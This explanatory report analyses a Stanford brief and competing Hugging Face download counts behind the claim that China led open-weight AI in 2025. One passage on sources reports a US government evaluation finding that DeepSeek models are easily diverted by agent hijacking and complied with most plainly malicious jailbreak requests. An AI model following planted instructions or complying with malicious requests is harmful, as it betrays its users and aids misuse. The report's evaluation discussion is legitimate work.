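# Stanford's finding that China took the lead in open-weight AI during 2025

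## The Stanford brief and what it claims

*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) is a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues on Chinese open-weight language models. These are AI systems of the kind behind chatbots, and anyone can download and run them. The brief surveys the Chinese organisations that build such models, compares four well-known model families, and collects figures on how widely people use them. The claim that China took "the global lead" comes from a January 2026 news article about the brief, The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The brief itself does not use those words and is more cautious.

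Five people wrote the brief. Caroline Meinhardt manages policy research at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and Sabina Nong is a research assistant there. Graham Webster edits DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese documents on technology policy. Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning are computer science professors who also hold posts at HAI. HAI and DigiChina released the brief together. DigiChina lists it under 16 December 2025, though the brief's comparison of models stops at 4 December. According to a note at the end, the views are the authors' own, so "Stanford found" is shorthand for what these five researchers concluded.

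### Weights, base models and derivatives

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or a paid interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the model "however they like" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), including in ways the developer would not want.

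"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though newspapers often use it to mean the same thing. An open-source model comes with its code and enough information about its training data for outsiders to study how the developer made it. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of HAI, dismisses weights without data as mere "open distribution". The distinction matters more now because models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). All four Chinese families that Meinhardt and colleagues profile come with weights, architecture and code, but the brief lists no training data for any of them. Any Chinese lead is therefore in open-weight models, not open-source AI.

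Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a US-based platform that hosts more than two million of them. Suppose a Kenyan insurance company wants a program that drafts replies to claims in Swahili. An engineer there downloads one of the smaller Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, from Hugging Face. She then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a few thousand of the company's old letters to adjust its weights slightly. The company runs the model on its own servers, so customers' letters stay within the company. Alibaba receives no fee and no record of what the model does.

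In this example, Qwen is the base model and the insurer's version is a derivative. Hugging Face has recorded a download, but it will list the derivative only if the insurer publishes it there, and the insurer has good reason not to because it trained the model on private letters. The public record also doesn't show how many letters the program answers. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that no central source has the full picture of how widely open models have spread, because people can run them on any adequate computer.

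### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek R1

Meinhardt and colleagues begin their history in October 2022, when the US government restricted China's access to the most advanced computing chips, which developers need to train large models, and to chipmaking equipment. Officials gave mainly military reasons, from weapons design to battlefield decision-making, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). A month later, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. China's government had published a national AI plan five years earlier, and Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had happened elsewhere.

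Chinese labs hurried to produce their own models. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many at first built on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, "and its architecture". That phrase covers two quite different practices, and they cite one case of each.

The first case used Meta's actual weights. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) report in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* that Llama's vocabulary covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, so each remaining character had to be split into three or four tokens (the small units in which a model reads and writes). They added 20,000 Chinese tokens, which cut one 28-character sentence from 35 tokens to 16, and then trained the model further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text.

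To make this affordable, Cui and colleagues left nearly all of Meta's weights unchanged, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes *Wx + BAx*. Only *B* and *A* change during training. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. In the team's basic versions, *B* had eight columns and *A* had eight rows, so for a *W* of this size the two thin tables together hold 65,536 numbers. Because the team also trained the model's vocabulary tables, they adjusted between 2% and 6% of all the weights. They published the results for others to use. The procedure needed at most 48 graphics processors and is a fair example of how a small team adapts someone else's model.

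The other case is Yi, a model from 01.AI, the startup of the investor Kai-Fu Lee. TechNode (2023) reported that in November 2023 a developer on Hugging Face noticed that Yi had exactly Llama's structure, with two components renamed. The company replied that it had drawn on published work. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, defended the company, saying that Llama's design contained no secret, that nearly all language models share the same building blocks, and that they differ mainly in their training data. 01.AI had used Llama's design with its own weights, so by the definitions above Yi is not a derivative of an American model, unlike Chinese LLaMA. Chinese labs did depend on Llama early on, but the extent is hard to measure, because two examples cannot establish how many labs built derivatives and how many used only the design.

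On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers). Investors had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close to the American ones at such low cost. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so some of its releases had both Chinese and American origins. It trained these models to imitate R1 by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

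### The headline and the brief

The brief opens with the takeaway that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" of their global counterparts in capabilities and adoption. Later, it says Chinese open models "now appear to be pulling ahead" of American ones in adoption, but cautions in the same sentence that adoption is hard to measure. On performance, it says Chinese developers are catching up "or, in some instances, overtaking" their American counterparts.

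Meinhardt and colleagues use their firmest wording in the conclusion, where they refer to "China's current edge in open-weight AI adoption" without qualifying it with "seem". They immediately add that this edge is only a year old and may not last forever. The headline in The Decoder therefore has some basis in the brief, but it turns an edge that might pass into a lead that China had "captured", and it changes adoption to "development". The second change is more misleading because readers will naturally take a lead in development to mean better research or better models, while the brief's firmest wording is about how many people had adopted the models.

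The body of the article is more cautious than its title. The first paragraph describes Chinese developers as "apparently" ahead in distribution, and the last paragraphs repeat the brief's cautions about test scores and about how recent the change is. The article also cites an estimate that is not in the brief. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, and that every top-ranked model since 2023 has been American. This is compatible with a Chinese lead in open-weight models, because Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind, and the best American models are closed.

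The brief is easy to confuse with Stanford's AI Index, HAI's regular statistical survey of the whole field. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 on the Index, whose summary said China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead". That statement covers AI in general, including closed models, and describes near parity, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a Chinese lead in open-weight models.

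### Whose figures they are

The brief combines original profiles of four model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5) and original policy analysis with measurements of adoption and performance made by others.

Longpre and colleagues, several of them Hugging Face employees, supplied the national shares from their analysis of the platform's internal download logs. The ATOM Project, an American initiative led by the researcher Nathan Lambert, supplied the counts by model family and most of the counts for derivatives. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, supplied another chart of derivatives. It had evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The performance figures came from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and from two indices that each combine many tests into one score,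 one published by Epoch AI and the other by the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Claim in the brief | Source of the figures |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, US developers 15.8% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models | ATOM Project |
| 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 had a Chinese base model | ATOM Project |
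| Since January 2025, uploads of derivatives of Alibaba and DeepSeek models have outpaced those of major US and European models | CAISI |
| DeepSeek's models give way to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) far more often than US models | CAISI |
| Nearly all of the 25 highest-ranked open-weight models are Chinese | Arena |
| Chinese open-weight models are catching up with the best models overall | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis |

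The first four rows come from three research groups whose findings agree, but all three drew their data from Hugging Face, so any distortion in that platform's records could affect them all. The groups processed the data differently. Longpre and colleagues covered 851,000 models of every type, including image generators, and counted each user at most once a day for each model. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 language models and count every request for a model's files. Meinhardt and colleagues also mention OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, so its records reflect actual use, but they give no figure from it.

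Some of these sources have a stake in the answer. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Lambert presents the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) project as a way to win investment for American open models, which he saw losing ground to China. A large Chinese lead helps that case. CAISI has the opposite stake. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presents the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But the evaluation's own chart shows more derivatives of Chinese models than of American ones. That figure deserves some extra trust because it runs against its publisher's message, and it also shows China ahead, as Lambert's does.

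Meinhardt and colleagues misreport one of CAISI's findings. They write that it found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking than comparable US models, a claim The Decoder repeated. In CAISI's own summary, that figure comes from a test of agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert a model from the task its user gave it. For jailbreaking, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. That ratio is also close to 12, so the error makes little difference here.

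### Use, performance and the number of developers

"Lead" can mean that more people use Chinese models, that the models perform better, or that more organisations in China build them. The brief contains evidence on all three, but the strength of that evidence varies widely.

The authors are most confident about use, and most of their numbers concern it. Downloads and derivatives are indirect evidence of use, and the Kenyan insurer shows how loosely that evidence can correspond to actual use. Better records have been slow to arrive. In a joint congressional report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

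Chinese open-weight models were clearly ahead of American ones on Arena in December 2025, but they still trailed the best closed models, "if only marginally", according to the brief. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, also distinguishes performance from use. It says top American models held a narrow lead in capability, while their makers risked losing the race for users worldwide. Chinese developers have since released stronger models. In August 2026, Stanford HAI described Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet, closer to the top American systems but not level with them.

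Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. This is enough to correct the impression that DeepSeek stood alone, which was their purpose. They give no matching count for the United States or Europe, so the brief cannot show that China leads in number of developers. The count also doesn't show that all these developers had users, since a single company's models could account for most of the downloads.

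## Download records by country

In the Stanford brief, Chinese developers account for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads and American developers for 15.8%, a lead of only 1.3 percentage points. Other published counts put China's share at 41%, 44% or 56%. All of these counts draw on Hugging Face's records and cover overlapping periods, but they use different rules for what to count and whom to credit. Longpre and colleagues, who produced the 17.1% figure, documented their method most fully.

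### From download logs to 17.1%

Hugging Face shows the public only the past 30 days of downloads for each model, but the internal logs that Longpre and colleagues used contain weekly totals from June 2020 to August 2025.

The researchers first limited the count to one download per user, model and day. If a company's test server fetches the same model 200 times a day for 30 days, a raw count rises by 6,000, but theirs rises by 30. They kept repeat downloads on different days because returning to a model is often the best available sign that someone still uses it. The drawback is that the test server still adds 30 downloads, even though nobody may have read the model's output.

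The researchers then dropped every model with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, reasoning that hardly anyone beyond the developer uses such models. This cut the number of models on the platform from 1.88 million to 851,000 but removed only 2.4% of the downloads. The remaining models had 2.2 billion downloads in total.

The team looked up each organisation by hand and assigned it to the country where it has its headquarters. They did not assign countries to individual users, to protect their privacy. Organisations that exist mainly online, or have no main base in one country, went into a category called "international/online".

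In the last step, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They did this to keep the figures from being swamped by the steady stream of downloads from software that loads old models automatically. For instance, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetches a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests, though people hardly use OPT-125M for anything else.

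Unaffiliated users had 33.8% of the downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 that passed these tests, and international or online groups had 23.8%. China followed with 17.1%, the United States with 15.8%, Britain with 3.6% and India with 3.4%. No other country had more than 1%.

Some of these national shares depend on very few uploaders. Britain's 3.6% equals the share of an account named "stable-diffusion", and India's 3.4% equals that of an account named "strangerzonehf", so each country's share probably comes almost entirely from one account. China's share is only somewhat less concentrated, with DeepSeek (9.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen (4.6%) making up 14.2 of its 17.1 percentage points.

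### What the age limit does to the comparison

The two figures are shares of the downloads of new models, although Meinhardt and colleagues present them as shares of all Hugging Face downloads. This difference favours China, because many of the old models that software keeps fetching are American, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's CLIP, which convert text and images into numbers for searching and sorting. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Longpre and colleagues removed the age limit as a check and found that models of this generation still accounted for a disproportionate share of recent downloads. They published the result as a chart without percentages. China's share of all downloads was probably lower than 17.1%, and the United States may still have been ahead.

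The limit makes sense for showing which models people are choosing now. When Longpre and colleagues tightened it to six months, the main trends kept their direction and the recent shifts became sharper. But a limit on age also favors developers who release often. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its Spring survey of the platform that interest in a model tends to peak almost immediately after release and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average. A lab that releases a new model every few months therefore gets several peaks within a year. Chinese companies greatly increased their releases in 2025, so some of their share reflects the number of models they released as well as the popularity of those models.

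The starting month may also matter. In the caption to their ranking, Longpre and colleagues describe the latest figures as covering models created between August 2024 and August 2025. That window would include Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, but exclude Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Lambert and Brand list a version of Llama 3.1 as the most downloaded model of its size. Because the margin was 1.3 points, a window that opened a month earlier could have put the United States first.

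"Created" also seems to refer to when a model was uploaded rather than when it was made. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, are among the ten most downloaded "new" models of the period, presumably because someone re-uploaded them. Together they account for 3.5% of the downloads.

### Downloads that belong to no country

Of the downloads counted, 57.6% were of models from uploaders with no recorded country. Some of these uploaders are in China or the United States, but the figures don't show how many.

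Many of these uploaders also had not trained a model from scratch. The largest was the community account of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. It had 16.4% of the downloads, more than all American organisations together. The account offers compressed versions of other developers' models that fit on ordinary machines. The 17.1% does not include downloads of its copies of Alibaba's Qwen models, because Longpre and colleagues count downloads by uploader and class LM Studio's account as international.

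Longpre and colleagues also assign credit in a second way, which they call recursive attribution. They trace a copy or derivative back through its listed parent models to the original base model, and credit that model's developer and country. The student's download counts for China under this rule. They used it for their charts of national shares over time, but evidently not for the ranking that contains the 17.1%, because LM Studio would not be the top developer if they had.

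It is hard to tell whether the second rule, recursive attribution, would widen or narrow China's lead. A repackaged version of Wan 2.1, a Chinese video generator, accounts for 1.2% of the downloads, almost as much as the gap between China and the United States. Recursive attribution would credit those downloads to China, but it would also move downloads of DeepSeek's Llama-based R1 models from China to the United States.

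According to Longpre and colleagues, the United States had over 60% of downloads before late 2022. Its later share of 15.8% is about 45 points lower, though the comparison is rough because the older figure comes from charts that use recursive attribution. China's entire share is 17.1%, so most of what American organisations lost must have gone to uploaders without a country. These are individuals and online communities, many of whom began adapting image generators after Stable Diffusion was released in 2022.

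### Five Chinese shares from one platform

Downloads assigned to a country make up 42.4% of the total. China accounts for 17.1% of all downloads and the United States for 15.8%, which are about 40% and 37% of the downloads assigned to a country. Excluding the unassigned downloads therefore more than doubles China's share, although its lead in number of downloads stays the same.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the public dashboard that Longpre and colleagues maintain alongside their study. The table gives China 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9%. In March 2026, Hugging Face put Chinese models at 41% of downloads "in the past year". Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, about 56% of the 2.04 billion total.

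| China's share | Source | What counts as a download | Period | Who gets credit for a repackaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues | One per user, model and day; models of every type, less than a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | The uploader |
| About 40% | The same data, without uploaders who have no country | As above | As above | The uploader, if it has a country |
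| 44.2% | Public dashboard, in The Decoder | Public counts, which include repeats; models less than a year old | 2025 | Not stated |
| 41% | Hugging Face | Not stated | "The past year", as of March 2026 | Not stated |
| About 56% | Lambert and Brand | Every request for a model's files; about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Nobody; the count covers the developers' own uploads |

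The dashboard differs from the paper mainly in how it counts repeat downloads. It uses Hugging Face's public figures, which Longpre and colleagues call less precise than the internal logs. The dashboard's percentages imply about 6.1 billion downloads for 2025 alone, nearly three times the paper's five-year total. Much of the difference must come from machines downloading the same files repeatedly.

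The dashboard and the paper may also count repackaged models differently. International and online groups have only 7.2% of downloads on the dashboard, although LM Studio's account alone had 16.4% in the paper. It is unclear from the table whether this is because the dashboard credits downloads of repackaged models to their base models, or because repeated automatic requests go mostly to the developers' own uploads and reduce everyone else's share.

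The Decoder's article confusingly describes over 44% of downloads as coming "from China", which sounds like where the downloaders are, although the table records where the models' developers are. The article then reports that DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads, a figure from the paper's count. Together, the two numbers suggest that other Chinese developers had the remaining 30 points, but they had only about three in the paper's count.

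Hugging Face did not explain how it calculated its 41% figure. In the same survey, it estimated that individuals and groups without a clear national base accounted for about half of all downloads over the past four years. If their share was similar in the past year, a Chinese share of 41% would leave less than a tenth of downloads for the United States and all other countries combined, which no other count supports. The 41% figure therefore probably either excludes downloads not attributed to a country, as in the 40% calculation above, or uses raw counts, as the dashboard does.

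The survey misreports at least one other number. It gives 49.6% as the share of all downloads that went to the 200 most downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues report that percentage for a sample of 2,875 models, which they built by combining the top 200 from every week over five years. This error doesn't prove the 41% wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on that figure, which the survey gives without a method.

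Lambert and Brand count only language models, so they exclude image generators and the models that convert text into numbers for search. Text generation made up just 20.3% of 2025 downloads in the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand. The 56% therefore omits most of what Longpre and colleagues count, including many older American models and the work of image-making communities. Lambert and Brand also sort all developers into three regions, the United States, China and Europe, with no category for individuals. Their list omits repackagers such as LM Studio, so the student's copy of Qwen would not be credited to anyone. They too classify developers by headquarters, and the result can be debatable. For example, they place Hugging Face's own small models under Europe, though the company is usually described as American.

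All five figures put China first, but its lead over the United States ranges from 1.3 percentage points in the paper to 21 in Lambert and Brand's count. The paper, which shows the smallest lead, comes closest to counting people because it removes most repeat downloads. Lambert and Brand come closer to the Stanford brief's subject, language models, but their count includes automated requests. It is fairly safe to conclude that China was ahead on Hugging Face by late 2025, at least among new models, but none of the percentages reliably measures the size of its lead.

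### The overtaking in July 2025

In Lambert and Brand's running total of downloads, China passed the United States in late July 2025. They describe three phases since the release of ChatGPT. European models led at first, entirely because of the French company Mistral. American models took the lead with Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. China then gained ground after the release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

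| Total downloads since November 2023 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Because these totals are cumulative, China's passed that of the United States in July, well after people had begun downloading more Chinese models than American ones. The United States was 80 million downloads ahead in March 2025, and China was 23 million ahead by the start of August, so Chinese models must have drawn about 103 million more downloads than American ones in those five months. The cumulative 56% also understates China's more recent share, since Chinese models made up about 62% of the downloads added between March 2025 and March 2026.

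By March 2026, China's lead over the United States had reached 428 million downloads. China gained on the United States by about 21 million downloads a month before August 2025 and by about 58 million a month afterwards. Part of this acceleration may come from a change in the data, which happened within weeks of China overtaking the United States. Up to 10 July 2025, Lambert and Brand used monthly records that Hugging Face gave them for six leading organisations, and they removed unusual spikes. From August 2025, they used their own daily records of every organisation and left the spikes in.

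The change affects all three regions, since American downloads after July 2025 also include their spikes. It probably didn't create the lead, which had been building for months. But it makes the growth rates unreliable, including the 11.9-fold growth in Chinese downloads in a year, because the calculation uses a cleaned total for one period and a partly uncleaned total for the other. The absolute numbers are also uncertain. Elsewhere in their report, Lambert and Brand put downloads of the models they track at over 3 billion for the same period, rather than 2.04 billion. They don't explain the difference, but the removed spikes may account for it.

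The Stanford brief appeared in December 2025, about four months after China took the lead. Even if its exact totals are off, the change it described was still accelerating.

### Later figures from 2026

*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), an article published in The Next Web on 8 August 2026, still gave the 41% figure in the present tense as the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads, although it described a year that had ended by March.

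Hugging Face published a Summer report six days later. Citing that report in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Zhang (2026) gave Qwen more than 3 billion downloads over six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These company totals are relevant to the national comparison because one Chinese developer had over four times the combined downloads of two of the largest American ones. They don't give a national share, because they leave out every other American developer and all uploaders not assigned to a country.

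The Summer report also shows that a small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the number of public models on the platform grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. Of these, 1.5% drew 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. One popular release can therefore change a country's share more than thousands of little-used models. In the count by Longpre and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 alone had 2.8% of downloads, more than twice China's lead over the United States.

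On 30 November 2026, Hugging Face released its Fall report, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*. A summary published the next morning, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), reported that Chinese models held most of the places among the platform's most popular open models. The Chinese news site gave the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the platform. A like takes one click and may come from someone who has never run the model, and Hugging Face had warned in the spring that likes do not always reflect use. The result is consistent with a continuing Chinese lead in attention, but likes do not measure downloads and cannot be used to update the 41% figure.

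### What a download can and cannot show

The national shares group downloads by the developer's country, so a Qwen download counts toward China's share whether it happens in Shanghai or Nairobi. This matters for the word "global" in the headline, because a lead based mostly on Chinese users would mean something quite different from one based on users abroad. Hugging Face reported in its Spring survey that people tend to use models most in the region where the developers are. Some of China's share is therefore domestic, but the national shares don't show how much.

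Downloads are also a poor measure of use. The Kenyan insurer would count as one download for years of letters, while a test server that fetches the same model every morning adds 365 downloads a year, even in the strictest of these counts. Lambert and Brand note that cloud companies may also keep their own copy of a model and serve many customers from it. Download counts therefore miss some of the heaviest use of both American and Chinese models.

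Automatic requests may skew the comparison. Lambert and Brand point out that they inflate the totals of small models in particular, because small models take few resources to load in tests. Qwen's small models are downloaded very often, so raw counts could exaggerate China's lead. The paper's daily limit reduces this problem, which may be one reason its gap is much narrower.

The figures in this section probably understate the use of Chinese models, at least in China, because they all exclude downloads of Qwen and other open-weight models from ModelScope, an Alibaba platform that mainly serves developers there. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that meaningful traffic may pass through ModelScope.

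The historical record also has gaps, because Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data. If a developer had deleted a model or made it private, the reconstruction omits all its past downloads.

Longpre and colleagues know most of these weaknesses and defend downloads as a measure by comparing them with the alternatives. They considered OpenRouter but judged its selection of models and its user base too limited. Mentions in scientific papers, entries in benchmark tests and links from other software each capture a narrower part of the field, whereas Hugging Face's logs cover every kind of model over five years. Lambert and Brand add that the other evidence they collected moves in the same direction as downloads. This supports the trend more than the size of the gap, since several imperfect measures can show the same country ahead by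 very different margins.

Longpre and colleagues weakened their claims when they revised their paper. In 2025 they called downloads "by far the most reliable metric" and wrote of market share and economic power. In the 2026 version they call downloads a proxy for relative attention and reuse, and mostly write "usage share" instead of "market share". They also warn against treating a country's share of downloads as a direct measure of its geopolitical strength.

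## Download records by model family and size

Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942.1 million of those, or 82%. All other Chinese developers together, including DeepSeek, had about 208 million.

Qwen is a model family, a line of models that a developer publishes under one name in several generations and sizes. Model names usually give the size in billions of parameters, so Qwen3.5-4B is a generation 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss follow the same pattern.

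### Qwen and its rivals

Qwen had passed Llama by September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. Lambert and Brand date their figures to the first of the month, so Qwen probably took the lead in August. By March 2026 Qwen had gained another 617 million downloads and Llama another 152 million, which brought Llama to 476.0 million, about half of Qwen's total.

Qwen overtook Llama by growing faster. Llama was still gaining about 25 million downloads a month, although Meta had stopped updating the models. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an early 2026 article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls them by far the most downloaded Western models. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024.

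All other families have far fewer downloads than these two. DeepSeek had 128.2 million by January 2026, when it overtook Mistral. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in the second half of 2025, had 79.0 million by March 2026, compared with 118.0 million for DeepSeek since July 2025. Nvidia's total since August was 30.7 million. Interconnects compares the adoption of models from Z.ai (the developer of GLM), Moonshot AI and MiniMax to "a rounding error". Most of the dozen or more Chinese developers in the Stanford brief therefore contribute very little to the download lead.

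In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, 2.2 times the 71.2 million of the next eight organisations combined. That was an unusually good month for Qwen because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand say the comparison holds for other periods too, but Qwen's lead was smaller in December 2025, when it had 87.5 million downloads, 1.4 times the 61.3 million of eight rivals combined.

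The eight rivals that Lambert and Brand name for December do not include Google, which turned out to be a serious omission.

### Two billion downloads or three

Hugging Face's Summer report of August 2026 lists about 2.045 billion downloads on the platform for Qwen so far that year, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Google's figure averages roughly 60 million a month. If Google's models were downloaded at that rate in December, adding them would have put the rivals' total above Qwen's, though Google's figure may include many models that do not generate text. In February, Qwen would have stayed ahead even with Google included.

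Alibaba put Qwen's total downloads at more than 3 billion. Zhang's article in the Global Times compared that number with the Google and Meta figures as if Hugging Face had counted all three in the same way. Qwen had a little over three times the combined downloads of Google and Meta by Hugging Face's figures, and more than four and a half times by Zhang's.

CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) best explains the difference. The article, which the Chinese trade-promotion council reprinted from the state newspaper China Daily, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope, whereas the 2.045 billion covers only Hugging Face downloads in 2026. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) instead reported that Qwen had gathered the 3 billion "in the past six months".

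The 3 billion figure fits the other records better as a cumulative total. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had at most about 700 million downloads before 2026. Adding 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion, which leaves a plausible few hundred million for ModelScope and everything else. If Qwen had reached 3 billion in six months, around a billion of those downloads would have had to come from other platforms.

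Hugging Face's figure implies about 290 million Qwen downloads a month, nearly double the February number. Some of the difference must be growth, and some may come from Qwen models that convert text into numbers for search, which Lambert and Brand leave out.

A later count supports the same conclusion, though it comes from The Stochastic Parrot, a website that AI models largely run and write. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) attributes each repackaged or adapted language model to its original developer. By this method, Qwen had 51% of language-model downloads in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. Copies on other people's accounts, which a count of Alibaba's own uploads would miss, made up 38% of Qwen's downloads. The site's percentages imply about 280 million downloads from Alibaba's own account that month, close to the monthly average in Hugging Face's report, which uses the same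 platform statistics.

### Why small models collect the downloads

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Those with 7 to 9 billion alone make up a third.

Small models are much easier to run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 gigabytes and needs a server with several expensive processors. R1 is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only a small part of its weights (37 billion) for each piece of text. This saves computation, but the server still has to store and load the whole file, so Lambert and Brand classify such models by their full size.

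Automated requests inflate the download totals of small models most, which widens the gap between small and large models. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. They don't say how much of this difference comes from automated requests and how much from people who prefer a cheaper model.

The pattern is even stronger across Hugging Face as a whole. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the Summer report, attributes 83% of all downloads ever recorded to models under 1 billion parameters and 1% to those above 100 billion. One small model for text search, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. A very large download total cannot by itself establish that Alibaba leads the world in AI, since hardly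 anyone would conclude that about the developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

Qwen has 44% of the downloads of models under 10 billion parameters, so small Qwen models make up about a third of all the downloads Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads. OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had 32.8 million combined. Some of these companies were hardly competing for the same users. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, according to The AI Wire.

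DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads. Lambert and Brand describe large models as the only class in which Qwen has no significant lead, but their list of the most downloaded models, from 23 May 2026, suggests that Qwen's weakness begins at a smaller size.

| Parameters | Most downloaded Chinese model | Most downloaded American model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million | Gemma-3-1b-it (Google), 36.5 million |
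| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, 206.8 million | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 68.6 million |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 133.8 million | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 37.6 million | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, 15.3 million | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B-A22B, 4.4 million | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million |
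| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8 million | Llama-3.1-405B, 20.6 million |

An American model comes first in four of the seven size classes. In two of those four, several popular Qwen models together have more downloads than the leading model. For example, the four Qwen models among the top ten with 10 to 50 billion parameters together have 111 million downloads, compared with 68.3 million for gpt-oss-20b. Between 50 and 100 billion, however, the Llama models in the top ten have 48 million downloads and the Qwen models 28 million. In the next class up, gpt-oss-120b alone has more than twice as many as the four Qwen models on the list. Qwen leads overall because it is strong in the small classes, where most of the downloads are.

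### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because small models collect so many more downloads, a simple ranking says little about whether a large model has done well. Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare a model only with others of its own size, at the same age:

*RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)*

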